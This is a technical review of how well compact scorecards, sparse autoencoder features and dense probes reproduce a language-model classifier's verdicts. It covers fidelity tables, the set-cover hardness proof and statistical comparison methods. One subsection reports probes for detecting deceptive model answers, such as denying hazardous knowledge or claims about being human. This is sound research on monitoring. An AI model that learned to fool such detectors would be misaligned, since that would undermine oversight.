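The dense probe that Gao and colleagues fitted to the toxicity verdicts had a perfect test score, while the 16-variable scorecard agrees with 90.5% of the verdicts. For the other tasks, the comparison is with the classifier's own last-layer weights, which form a linear probe with perfect fidelity. The scorecard's shortfall against this probe is therefore 100% minus its fidelity:

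| Task | Shortfall at K = 16 | Shortfall at K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Formality | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Toxicity | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| IMDB | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Sentiment | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Sarcasm | 25.0 | 17.2 |

The scorecard's shortfall can't all be attributed to its short length, because the scorecard and the last-layer probe read different positions. The probe reads the end of the prompt, where the model has already computed the verdict. The scorecard reads only the earlier text positions and is not allowed to use the words that name the labels. A dense probe restricted to the same positions would probably also score below 100%, and any shortfall it shared with the scorecard would not be due to compactness.

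### Where the fidelity goes

Between the hidden states and the scorecard's output, fidelity can be lost in at least four ways. The readout replaces hidden states with word scores, the conversion to yes or no discards most of what the scores contain, the budget excludes most of the words, and the form of the rule limits how it can combine the rest. Several of the published comparisons bear on one or more of these:

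| Change | Effect on mean fidelity | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the Jacobian from the lens | +0.9 points (four tasks) | nothing |
| Use autoencoder features instead of words | +1.8 (four tasks) | how a condition becomes yes or no |
| Read layer 14 alone instead of ten layers | −1.8 | the number of places a word can turn up |
| Use the best pair instead of the top-ranked pair | +1.0 | nothing |
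| Go from 16 variables to 64 | +2.5 | nothing |
| Use a five-condition formula instead of a 16-variable scorecard | −2.8 | the number of variables |

These effects can't be added up to explain the shortfall, because the researchers measured them at different budgets and on different sets of tasks, and fixing one step may change how much is lost at another.

**Readout.** The plain vocabulary readout applies the model's normalization and output vectors directly to an earlier hidden state, without the Jacobian. At K = 16, it averages 90.8% fidelity on the four tasks, against 89.9% for the Jacobian lens. The difference is about five or six texts per test set, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the Jacobian improves fidelity. It does make the variable names more readable. Of the 64 variables selected with the Jacobian lens for these tasks, 63 are complete English words. With the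 plain readout, 24 are complete English words, 29 are tokens in other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, and 11 are fragments such as *pekt*. Gao and colleagues accepted the slightly lower fidelity to get conditions that people can read.

Autoencoder features average 91.7%, with larger differences between tasks:

| Task | Jacobian lens | Plain readout | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
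| Formality | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 86.2% | 81.7% |
| IMDB | 89.5% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

On toxicity, formality and IMDB, 16 autoencoder features have higher fidelity than 64 words. A rule of the same length and form thus does better with other variables, so a good part of the fidelity lost by the 16-word scorecard comes from using words. However, the features have no names, and Gao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each task's own construction texts, whereas the lens used only Wikipedia passages. The yes-or-no test also differs, since a feature counts as active when its activation somewhere in the text reaches half of its maximum on the construction split. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the vocabulary and the yes-or-no conversion.

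A language model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden states at the final position can depend on the whole text. When Gao and colleagues ignored that position, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 85.5% on toxicity and from 84.3% to 82.3% on sentiment. They did not refit the scorecard's weights, and doing so might have recovered some of the loss.

Converting each word's scores to a yes-or-no value treats a word that ranks third once in a long review the same as one that ranks first throughout, and it ignores a word that always ranks fourth. No published comparison isolates the effect of this conversion. One could measure it by keeping the same 16 words and fitting the scorecard to each word's highest score in the text instead. If fidelity on toxicity rose from 90.5% to, say, 97%, the conversion would be the main problem, and a rule with a few levels per variable might be worth the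 extra complexity.

**Choosing K variables.** For rules with two variables, Gao and colleagues could check the ranking against every possible pair. The best pair on the construction split has a mean test fidelity of 82.1%, compared with 81.1% for the two top-ranked variables. Ignoring overlap therefore lowers fidelity only slightly at K = 2, by at most 2.2 points on any task. Whether this holds at K = 16 is unknown, because a pool of 6,550 candidates has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets of 16, too many to try.

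The effect of the limit itself varies by task. Raising K from 16 to 64 adds 7.8 points on sarcasm, where the cap was clearly excluding useful words. It adds only 0.3 on toxicity, so most of the 9.5-point shortfall there must have other causes, such as the readout, the conversion or the scorecard's inability to represent combinations of conditions.

**Form.** The five-condition formulas average 86.0%, 2.8 points below the 16-variable scorecards, but they use fewer than a third as many variables. Scorecards restricted to the four top-ranked variables average 85.0%, and those with eight average 87.1%, so the formulas do about as well as scorecards of similar size. The formulas had an advantage because their five conditions were chosen from 16, and a scorecard whose variables were chosen the same way might beat them. Either way, most of the 2.8-point gap seems to come from using fewer variables,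 as in the earlier example of the 15-way vote.

**New texts.** Fidelity also drops between the construction split and the test set. The average for the best single condition falls from 79.7% to 76.8%, and for the best pair from 84.5% to 82.1%. Part of the drop occurs because picking the best of thousands of candidates inflates its construction score. Another part may occur because Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned each classifier on three quarters of its construction examples, and a classifier's internal states may separate the two labels more cleanly on texts it was trained on. Fitting the rules to verdicts on texts the classifier had never seen would show whether this matters.

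### The fewest variables for 90% fidelity

One can also fix the fidelity and look for the smallest budget that reaches it, rather than measure fidelity at a fixed budget. Gao and colleagues define the *minimum state budget* as the smallest K for which some permitted rule disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction δ of inputs, and they set δ to 10%.

This number depends on the permitted variables. The results below are for conditions from the Jacobian lens, combined in a scorecard.

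Finding the minimum is NP-hard, and Gao and colleagues prove this by a reduction from *set cover*. In that problem, one has a list of items and a collection of sets, and must pick as few sets as possible so that every item is in at least one of them. Any set-cover problem can be rewritten as a search for a short rule:

1. Create one toxic comment for each item, and one non-toxic comment.
2. Create one condition for each set. It holds for the comments whose items are in the set, and never for the non-toxic comment.
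3. Look for the rule with the fewest conditions that gets every comment right.

If a selection of sets covers all the items, the rule "toxic if at least one of the selected conditions holds" makes no mistakes, and a scorecard can express it with equal weights and a low threshold. Conversely, if a rule makes no mistakes, every toxic comment must satisfy at least one of its conditions, because otherwise the rule would classify that comment the same way as the non-toxic one. The corresponding sets therefore cover every item, and the shortest perfect rule has exactly as many conditions as the smallest cover has sets.

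The example with *hate*, *angry* and *viol* is a set-cover problem with six items and three sets. Its smallest cover is *hate* and *viol*. Any method that always found the shortest rule quickly would also solve every set-cover problem quickly, and no known method can do that.

The proof concerns perfect fidelity and the hardest possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out finding the minimum in particular cases. Gao and colleagues tried every rule with one or two variables. Even the largest pool has only about 21 million pairs of variables, compared with 47 billion triples.

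For each pair of conditions, the construction examples fall into four groups according to which of the two hold. The best rule outputs the more common verdict in each group. A scorecard can represent this rule unless it gives one verdict when exactly one condition holds and the other verdict otherwise. In that case, the search changes the output for the group where the change adds the fewest errors.

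The search covers only words that passed the 3% filter, so Gao and colleagues also had to show that no rarer word could change the answer. Adding a rarer word to a rule can alter the output on fewer than 3% of the examples, so it can raise fidelity by less than 3 points.

They could settle the minimum for three of the six tasks:

| Task | Best single condition | Best pair | Minimum for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
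| SMS spam | 96.7% | 97.7% | 1 |
| Toxicity | 83.2% | 90.5% | 2 |
| Formality | 85.3% | 89.8% | 3 |

For formality, the best pair falls just short of the 90% target, and a rarer word could raise the best single condition to at most 88.3%, so two variables are not enough. The three top-ranked variables reach the target. The margin is only 0.2% of 2,400 examples, or about five sentences. For sentiment, IMDB and sarcasm, the search shows only that the minimum is at least three variables.

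All these values are from the construction split, and they don't carry over to new texts. The best pair for toxicity has a fidelity of 90.5% on the construction split but 86.3% on the test set. Among the budgets Gao and colleagues tested, the ranked scorecard for toxicity first exceeds 90% on new comments at K = 16. The scorecard for IMDB first exceeds 90% at K = 32, and those for sentiment and sarcasm are still below 90% at K = 64.

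## What dense and sparse readouts have achieved in experiments

Gao and colleagues fitted their rules to a classifier's decisions, which few other researchers have done. Most of the experiments in this section instead train probes on a model's internal activations to predict gold labels or whether the input contains some concept. The probe is then the classifier, and its score measures accuracy. That score can be low because the activations don't contain the answer, whereas a classifier's decision can always be read from its last layer. These results therefore give only indirect evidence about the trade-off between fidelity and compactness, through the gap between dense and sparse probes on the same activations.

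### Before sparse autoencoders

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted the final layers of trained image classifiers with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. One of these classifiers sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and its original final layer scores each class with a weighted sum of 2,048 features. After refitting, about 20 features per class were enough to keep accuracy within a few percentage points of the original. Refitting did not change the features, so a person still had to work out what each of the 20 responded to.

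In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how the accuracy of a *k-sparse probe*, which may use at most k neurons, changes as k grows. They tested more than 100 properties in seven language models. The model has a neuron for a property if one neuron does as well as hundreds, and the property is spread over many neurons if accuracy keeps rising with k. J-Miner's table of fidelity at different budgets shows a similar relationship, with named conditions in place of neurons and verdicts in place of properties.

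### One, 20 and 100 features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several budgets with a dense probe on eight language models. They used four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news items (four labels) and the emotion in short messages (six labels). For each text, they averaged every SAE feature's activation over the first 64 tokens. They then ranked the features by how much information their firing gave about the label, and fitted a logistic regression to the top k. The dense probe used the same kind of average over the hidden state's coordinates. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four tasks:

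| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
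| Mean | 58.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 84.3 |

On average, 20 features score about 6 points below the dense probe, and 100 features score about 2 points below it. The choice of features matters a great deal, since 20 random ones average only 47%. A single feature does badly partly because two of the tasks have more than two labels, and one number can hardly separate six emotions, for example.

With 100 features, the gap is just over one point in the three smallest models and between two and four points in the other five. One possible reason for the larger gap in the bigger models is that Delisle and Tan trained every autoencoder on the same five million tokens. The bigger models have wider hidden states and needed larger dictionaries, which may have been trained less well.

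These readouts are short, but they aren't yet rules that a person could follow, because someone would have to interpret 20 numbered features and then weigh their average activations. The features also depend on chance. When Delisle and Tan retrained an autoencoder from a different random start, between a third and a little over half of its features had no close match in the new dictionary. Two researchers could therefore build equally accurate 20-feature readouts for the same task and give different reasons, which is also a problem with dense weights.

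Even fewer features are enough in Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* They studied 26 fact patterns that legal experts use to compare trade-secret cases, such as "the plaintiff adopted no security measures". One language model wrote short passages that each express a pattern, others checked the labels, and in a sample of 220 passages a human audit agreed with 217 of them. Zhang and Ashley then fitted readouts to the average activations of three small models and scored them by AUC, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one (0.5 for guessing). At each model's middle layer, the averages over the 26 patterns were:

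| Readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The probe on the full hidden state is close to 1 for every pattern. (For that probe, Zhang and Ashley picked the best of three layers on the test set, but this can hardly have mattered, because the scores were between 0.998 and 1.)

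When positive examples are rare, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores under each label follow normal curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to classifying about 88% of the passages under each label correctly. A typical pattern has about 135 positive passages in the test set and roughly 3,800 negative ones. A single feature would then find about 118 of the positives and raise about 470 false alarms, while five features would find about 127 and raise about 220. Going from one feature to five therefore cuts false alarms by about half, though it adds less than 0.04 to the AUC.

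The task was also easy, since a classifier that only counts words and word pairs had a nearly perfect AUC too. The passages could therefore be sorted by their wording, and the features may respond to that wording rather than to the legal idea. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is the best single one for both "the information could be learned by reverse engineering" and "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". A lawyer needs to tell these apart, but a one-feature readout probably detects only that the passage is about reverse engineering.

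### The dispute over SAE features

Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE features are useful for classification, partly because they mix up two kinds of probe. A probe on a few SAE features is a sparse readout, like the ones above, but a probe on all of them usually has far more weights than a dense probe. For example, one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has 131,072 features, while the model's hidden state has 3,584 coordinates. If a probe on all the features does well, the autoencoder has kept the relevant information, but the probe is not a short rule.

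*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes in four settings where a ready-made vocabulary of concepts ought to help: scarce training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results. This is a stricter test than comparing an SAE probe with one fixed baseline, because any method will win on some datasets by luck.

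A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), which covers the detection of harmful intent in users' prompts. Their dense probe was almost perfect, even on prompts unlike its training data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team also fitted a dense probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state. That probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had apparently lost useful information. The limit on the number of features therefore can't be the whole explanation in this case, because the dense probe on the reconstruction had no such limit.

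Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If someone already has labelled examples of harmful intent, a dense probe will find the direction directly, and an autoencoder adds little. But an autoencoder may find a concept nobody had thought to label. This seems right to me, and it matters for explaining verdicts because someone auditing the faulty classifier from earlier, which labelled every comment about one football club toxic, would not know to label mentions of the club.

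Unlike the two negative studies, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that a logistic regression on all the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features usually beat both a word-counting baseline and a dense probe. They used published SAEs for three Gemma 2 models, summed each feature's activation over a text's tokens, and set the feature to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They scored the probes by macro F1, which combines, for each label, the share of its examples that a probe finds with the share of predictions of that label that are right, then averages over the labels. In toxicity detection across several languages, the full set of SAE features scored 0.85 to 0.90, the dense probe 0.80 to 0.85, and small selections of features 0.75 to 0.80.

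But Gallifant and colleagues' dense probe read only the last token's hidden state, while the SAE features came from the whole text. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, 20 SAE features averaged 78.2% accuracy when pooled over tokens and 66.3% when taken from only the last token. That 12-point difference is larger than Gallifant and colleagues' advantage over the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues also saw promising results from pooled SAE features, but found that simple baselines could match them once they too read many tokens. So Gallifant and colleagues' results don't establish that the SAE features themselves were better. A dense probe on the average hidden state would have been a fairer comparison.

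Probing only the last token is less limiting when the model has been asked to classify the text, because its verdict can then be read at that position in the last layers. When a general-purpose model is only reading a review, nothing requires it to summarize the sentiment at the final full stop.

Nobody has isolated how much yes-or-no conditions hurt J-Miner's performance, but Gallifant and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence about such conditions. Converting the full set of features to yes or no did about as well as their best alternative, which kept the real values of only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token. When they kept only the strongest features per token and then converted those, scores could get worse. With tens of thousands of features, many weak yes-or-no signals can probably make up for the detail that each one loses, but a rule with 16 conditions has far fewer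 signals to combine.

They also found that selections of 10 to 50 features transferred between languages with a higher average score than the full set, although the full set had the best peak scores. This could happen if the full set includes many features tied to one language. A short readout can therefore be more robust than a full one, contrary to the DeepMind team's result. Neither study varied enough conditions to show when to expect each result.

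One of their experiments comes closer to predicting a model's own behaviour. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B factual questions, had another model grade the answers, and used SAE features to predict whether each answer would be right. Features from the smaller 2B model predicted this nearly as well as the 9B model's own features, and sometimes better. The smaller model cannot contain the larger one's decision process, so the probe must have picked up something about the questions, such as their difficulty. A probe fitted to a classifier's verdicts could likewise predict them from properties of the inputs without capturing how the classifier decides.

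### Equal inputs, little difference

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, avoided the pooling problem by running the same probes on both representations of the same layer. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive responses and tested them on four other datasets of lies, using a layer two thirds of the way up Gemma-2-27B. The SAE version had 131,072 features, and the probes could use all of them. The AUCs for logistic regression, and for a reference probe trained and tested within each dataset, were:

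| Test data | Dense | SAE | Dense, trained on the same dataset | SAE, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about being human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The similar scores in the first two columns are weak evidence that the two probes are equally good. On three of the four datasets, neither probe does noticeably better than guessing, and any two detectors that perform at chance will have similar scores. On the last dataset, both score well below 0.5, so they tend to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction learned from plain fabrications points the wrong way for a model that denies having dangerous knowledge.

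The last two columns are more informative because the probes work there. The reference probe reads the hidden state after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, and its AUC differs by at most 0.03 between the two representations. All the SAE features together therefore carry about as much usable information about these lies as the hidden state does. The training data affected the scores more than the representation did. Training within the same dataset raises the AUC by 0.13 to 0.45, although part of that rise may come from the follow-up question.

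### Better dictionaries

If SAE probes do no better than dense ones, the autoencoder may have learned a poor dictionary. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by the share of the hidden states' variance that it reconstructs, but this measure can be misleading. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, because a few tokens have enormous activations. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed 99.96% of the total variance but failed to reconstruct a third of the variance outside that direction.

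That direction is almost irrelevant to the four classification tasks. A dense probe is as accurate without it as with it (86.3% against 86.2% for Qwen), while a probe that reads only that direction gets 39%. An autoencoder can therefore score very well on reconstruction by reproducing a part that classification doesn't need. Delisle and Tan retrained their autoencoders with the direction removed, which cut the remaining error by a third for Qwen, but accuracy with 20 features changed by less than one point on average in every model.

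*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used an older method, *sparse coding*, instead of an SAE. An SAE finds the active features in a single pass through a trained encoder. Sparse coding solves a small optimization problem for each hidden state, looking for a few dictionary directions that add up to it, and adjusts the dictionary to improve these solutions. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, probes on all the resulting codes averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for SAE features and 95.6% for the raw hidden state. With the much smaller Pythia-70M, the three scores were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%.

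Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight Gemma datasets, so a better dictionary helps. But sparse coding led the dense probe by only 0.2 points overall, and did worse than the probe on two datasets. The tests were also easy for every method, because the test texts resembled the training texts and the probes could use all 16,384 features.

### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such tests miss a weakness shared by linear probes and SAEs. Under superposition, both can fail on new combinations of concepts, even when each concept appeared in training.

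The three vectors from the earlier example, at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, show how this can happen to a probe. Suppose every training comment contains either an insult and a threat, or a threat and a slur, and the probe must detect insults. Adding the vectors gives two hidden states:

- insult and threat: (0.5, 0.87)
- threat and slur: (−1, 0)

The widest-margin boundary runs halfway between the two training states. A new comment containing an insult and a slur has the hidden state (0.5, −0.87), which is equally far from both, so it lies on the boundary and the probe can only guess. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.25 would have classified all three states correctly, but the training data gave no reason to prefer it. Someone who knew the three vectors could also solve the problem, because an insult plus a slur is the only combination of at most two vectors that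 produces this state.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial data in which concepts vary in strength and sometimes no linear boundary classifies every combination correctly. They held back certain combinations from training and tested on those. When they gave the sparse-coding method the true dictionary, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. With a learned dictionary, it reached 92% on problems with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. On larger problems it did worse than the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw hidden state at any size.

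To find the weak part of the SAE, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with the slower optimization. Recovery of the concepts hardly improved, because the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong and no method of searching for a sparse combination can correct that. More training data didn't help the SAE either, although it helped sparse coding a lot. They therefore read the negative results of 2025 as a failure to learn good dictionaries, not as evidence against describing hidden states by a few active concepts.

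This is plausible for their artificial data, where the hidden states are sums of a few concept vectors. Part of the dispute is whether language models' hidden states also have this structure. A test on real text would need a dataset with known combinations of concepts held out, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public one.

The classifier's own last-layer weights reproduce its verdict even on unusual combinations of concepts, but a fitted probe may not. Two probes can both match every verdict in an ordinary test set, and one can still fail on a comment that combines an insult with a slur if the test set had no such comments.

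### Concepts trained on the verdict

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's verdicts to train an autoencoder, in a method called ClassifSAE. A small classifier is trained alongside the autoencoder to predict the verdict from only some of its features. This encourages the autoencoder to put whatever matters for the verdict into those features. A further penalty discourages features that are active on more than about a tenth of the texts.

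Le Bail and colleagues compared it with four other ways of extracting 20 concepts from a classifier's late layer, at the position used to predict the label (or the corresponding summary position in models that process the whole text at once). They tested seven language models on news topics, IMDB reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. To check whether the concepts were sufficient, they rebuilt the hidden state from the 20 concepts alone, passed it through the rest of the classifier, and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same.

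They also measured how coherent the concepts were, by having a separate model compare the sentences that activate the same concept. The last column below gives the average similarity of such sentences, in standard deviations above that of random pairs from the same dataset. All figures are averages over the seven models:

| Method | Verdicts preserved | Texts on which a concept is active | Similarity |
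|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 51% | 0.12 |
| Independent component analysis | 98.2% | 100% | 0.02 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 9% | 0.41 |
| Ordinary SAE | 94.9% | 30% | 0.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 32% | 0.28 |

The two methods that preserve the most verdicts have the least coherent concepts. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, activates every concept on every text, so its 20 numbers work much like a small dense readout. ClassifSAE scores one to two points lower than these two methods on preserving verdicts, but only about two of its 20 concepts are active on a typical text. It beats the ordinary SAE on all three measures, so training on the verdict improved the features.

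The 96.9% isn't comparable with the 88.8% that J-Miner's scorecards averaged with 16 words. ClassifSAE's concepts have real-valued strengths, which the network's own final layers convert into a decision, whereas a scorecard must reach a decision using only yes-or-no conditions. ClassifSAE also reads the position where the network is forming its decision. At the last layer, a single direction is enough to preserve every decision in a two-label task, so 20 directions just below that layer should preserve nearly all of them. It is harder to make the directions mean something other than "label 1" and "label 0".

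A feature trained on verdicts can score well simply by copying the label. Le Bail and colleagues found that their concepts did not do this. On the news task, they found separate concepts within a topic, including one for technology companies and one for cybersecurity and spam. A reader who saw such a concept behind a verdict would learn more than the label. But people chose these names afterwards by looking at the sentences, and a similarity score of 0.41 is low enough that many sentences may not fit them.

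## How to compare a probe and a rule on the same target

In several of the experiments above, the readouts differed in more than size. Sometimes one used the whole text while the other used only the last token. A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the property under study. Even then, high fidelity can be misleading, because a rule can agree with a classifier just because both are right on the same easy inputs.

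### Fitting both readouts

The probe and the rule should both be fitted to the classifier's verdicts. Using a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh measured how much the choice of target matters. A neural network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear regression fitted directly to the costs had an R² of 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions accounted for 92% of their variance, but its R² on the true costs was only 0.67. The surrogate described the network well but predicted costs less accurately than the direct regression. If someone fits a probe to the verdicts and a rule to gold labels, part of the difference between their scores comes from the difference in targets.

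The probe and the rule also have to be tested on the same inputs. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 on that range and on the highest incomes, but only 0.29 on the lowest. A probe and a rule tested on different samples could differ by that much even if neither were better.

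The choice of layer can matter even more. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of networks that classify rows of a table given other, labelled rows. For TabPFNv2, one of these networks, the rule is a vote in which each labelled row counts for its own label, weighted by the attention it receives at layer 9. The vote averaged 80.4% accuracy over 49 datasets, compared with 61.7% for a linear classifier on the network's final representation. But a linear probe at layer 9 reached 78%, so most of the 19-point gap came from the difference in layer.

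In *J-Miner*, the dense probe and the scorecard had the same construction and test splits but used different positions. To separate the effects, one could fit a series of readouts to the same verdicts:

1. a dense probe at the end of the prompt
2. a dense probe on the hidden states averaged over the scorecard's own layers and text positions
3. a logistic regression on all the candidate conditions
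4. scorecards with 64, 16, 4 and 1 conditions

The drop from 1 to 2 would show the effect of the positions (and of averaging), and the drop from 2 to 3 would show the effect of using named yes-or-no conditions. Only the drop from 3 to 4 is due to keeping the rule short. Gao and colleagues published results for 1 and 4.

Both readouts also need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries many layers and penalties for the probe but leaves the rule at its default settings, the gap between them will look too large. Tuning on the test set inflates whichever readout gets more attempts. Gao and colleagues avoided this by fixing the range of layers in advance. They also refitted the 16-variable scorecards ten times per task, using conditions from layer 14 up to a different later layer each time. On sentiment, test fidelity ranged from 81.5% to 86.3%, compared with 84.3% for the fixed range.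 Picking the best of the ten for every task would have raised mean fidelity by nearly a point, about as much as switching from the Jacobian lens to the plain readout. A researcher who wants to tune should set aside part of the construction split for it.

Finally, a comparison at one budget can mislead. On SMS spam, a scorecard with one internal condition has 95.0% fidelity, while one based on a single word of the message has 73.3%. With 32 variables each, the figures are 98.7% and 94.0%, so ordinary words do nearly as well as the internal conditions that seemed indispensable at K = 1. On toxicity, sentiment and film reviews, the word-based scorecards are still at 75% or below with 32 words. Only the whole curve of fidelity against size shows this difference between the tasks.

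### Correcting for the commoner label

When one label is much more common, a useless rule can have high fidelity. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let e be the agreement expected if the rule and the classifier assigned labels independently, each at its own rates. Then

κ = (fidelity − e) / (1 − e),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the earlier example where both scores label 10% of comments toxic, the short score had a fidelity of 84% and e was 82%, so κ is only 0.10. A rule that always outputs "non-toxic" has 90% fidelity and a κ of zero.

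*Balanced fidelity* is a simpler correction. It averages the fidelity on inputs with one verdict and the fidelity on inputs with the other. For the same two rules, it is 55% and 50%, respectively.

Biloš and colleagues accept a rule as faithful if κ is at least 0.8 on held-out data, its accuracy is within 3 points of the network's, and its predicted probabilities correlate at 0.85 or higher with the network's. The rule must also pass an intervention test on the network. The vote for TabPFNv2 met all four conditions on 40 of the 49 datasets, and a different rule for a network called TabICLv2 met them on 43. For a third network, Mitra, the best rule was also a vote, but its accuracy was 4.5 points too low. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-offs are conventional, though shifting the correlation and accuracy cut-offs by 0.05 changed the counts by only a few datasets.

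J-Miner's test sets are nearly balanced, so the correction changes little there. If each 16-variable scorecard outputs the two labels about as often as its classifier does, the first two criteria give:

| Task | Fidelity | κ | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.3% | 0.97 | 0.3 points |
| Formality | 95.3% | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| IMDB | 89.5% | 0.79 | 6.5 |
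| Sentiment | 84.3% | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 0.50 | 15.0 |

Three of the six scorecards pass both tests. The sarcasm scorecard agrees with three quarters of the verdicts, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Paired tests

*McNemar's test* compares two readouts on the same inputs, using only the inputs where one matches the classifier's verdict and the other doesn't. On SMS spam, Gao and colleagues' scorecard matched 295 of 300 verdicts, and a scorecard over 16 literal words matched 277. They report p = 0.00012, which corresponds to 20 messages where only the first scorecard matched and 2 where only the second did. If the two were equally good, each of these 22 messages would be equally likely to favor either scorecard, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.00012.

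The test gives only a p-value, so a *paired bootstrap* is a useful addition for showing the size of the difference. Gao and colleagues drew 10,000 new test sets from the original inputs with replacement, kept both scorecards' outputs for each input together, and recomputed the difference each time. For SMS spam the difference is 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 9.3.

A test set may be too small to distinguish even a perfect probe from a good rule. A probe that matched all 300 SMS verdicts would beat the 16-variable scorecard on five messages and lose on none. If the two methods were equally faithful, this would be like five coin tosses all landing the same way, which has a 1 in 16 chance (p = 0.06). The classifier's own last-layer weights don't need this test because the algebra guarantees perfect fidelity, but a probe fitted at an earlier layer would need to be tested on more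 messages.

Both methods treat the fitted readouts as fixed and account only for chance in the choice of test inputs. They can't show whether the result would hold for another classifier fine-tuned on the same task. Each J-Miner task has only one Qwen3.5-0.8B classifier, so testing this would require fine-tuning several copies with different random seeds and repeating the whole comparison for each.

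### Agreement from being right

Two accurate predictors agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a classifier with accuracy a and a rule with accuracy r make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected fidelity is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

The toxicity classifier has an accuracy of 85.5%, and its 16-variable scorecard has an accuracy of 84.3%. If their errors were independent, the scorecard would be expected to agree with the classifier on 74.4% of comments. The observed agreement, or fidelity, is 90.5%, so the scorecard must share many of the classifier's errors. In a test set of 600 comments, the classifier makes 87 errors and the scorecard makes 94. Both would be wrong on about 14 comments if the errors were independent, but they are both wrong on 62.

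The next table repeats this calculation for each task. Its last column comes from a control in which Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 conditions but refitted the weights to the gold labels. All the figures are percentages of verdicts matched:

| Task | Expected with independent errors | Fitted to verdicts | Refitted to gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Formality | 88.1 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
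| Toxicity | 74.4 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| IMDB | 83.8 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| Sentiment | 74.9 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Sarcasm | 68.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Mean | 81.0 | 88.8 | 88.7 |

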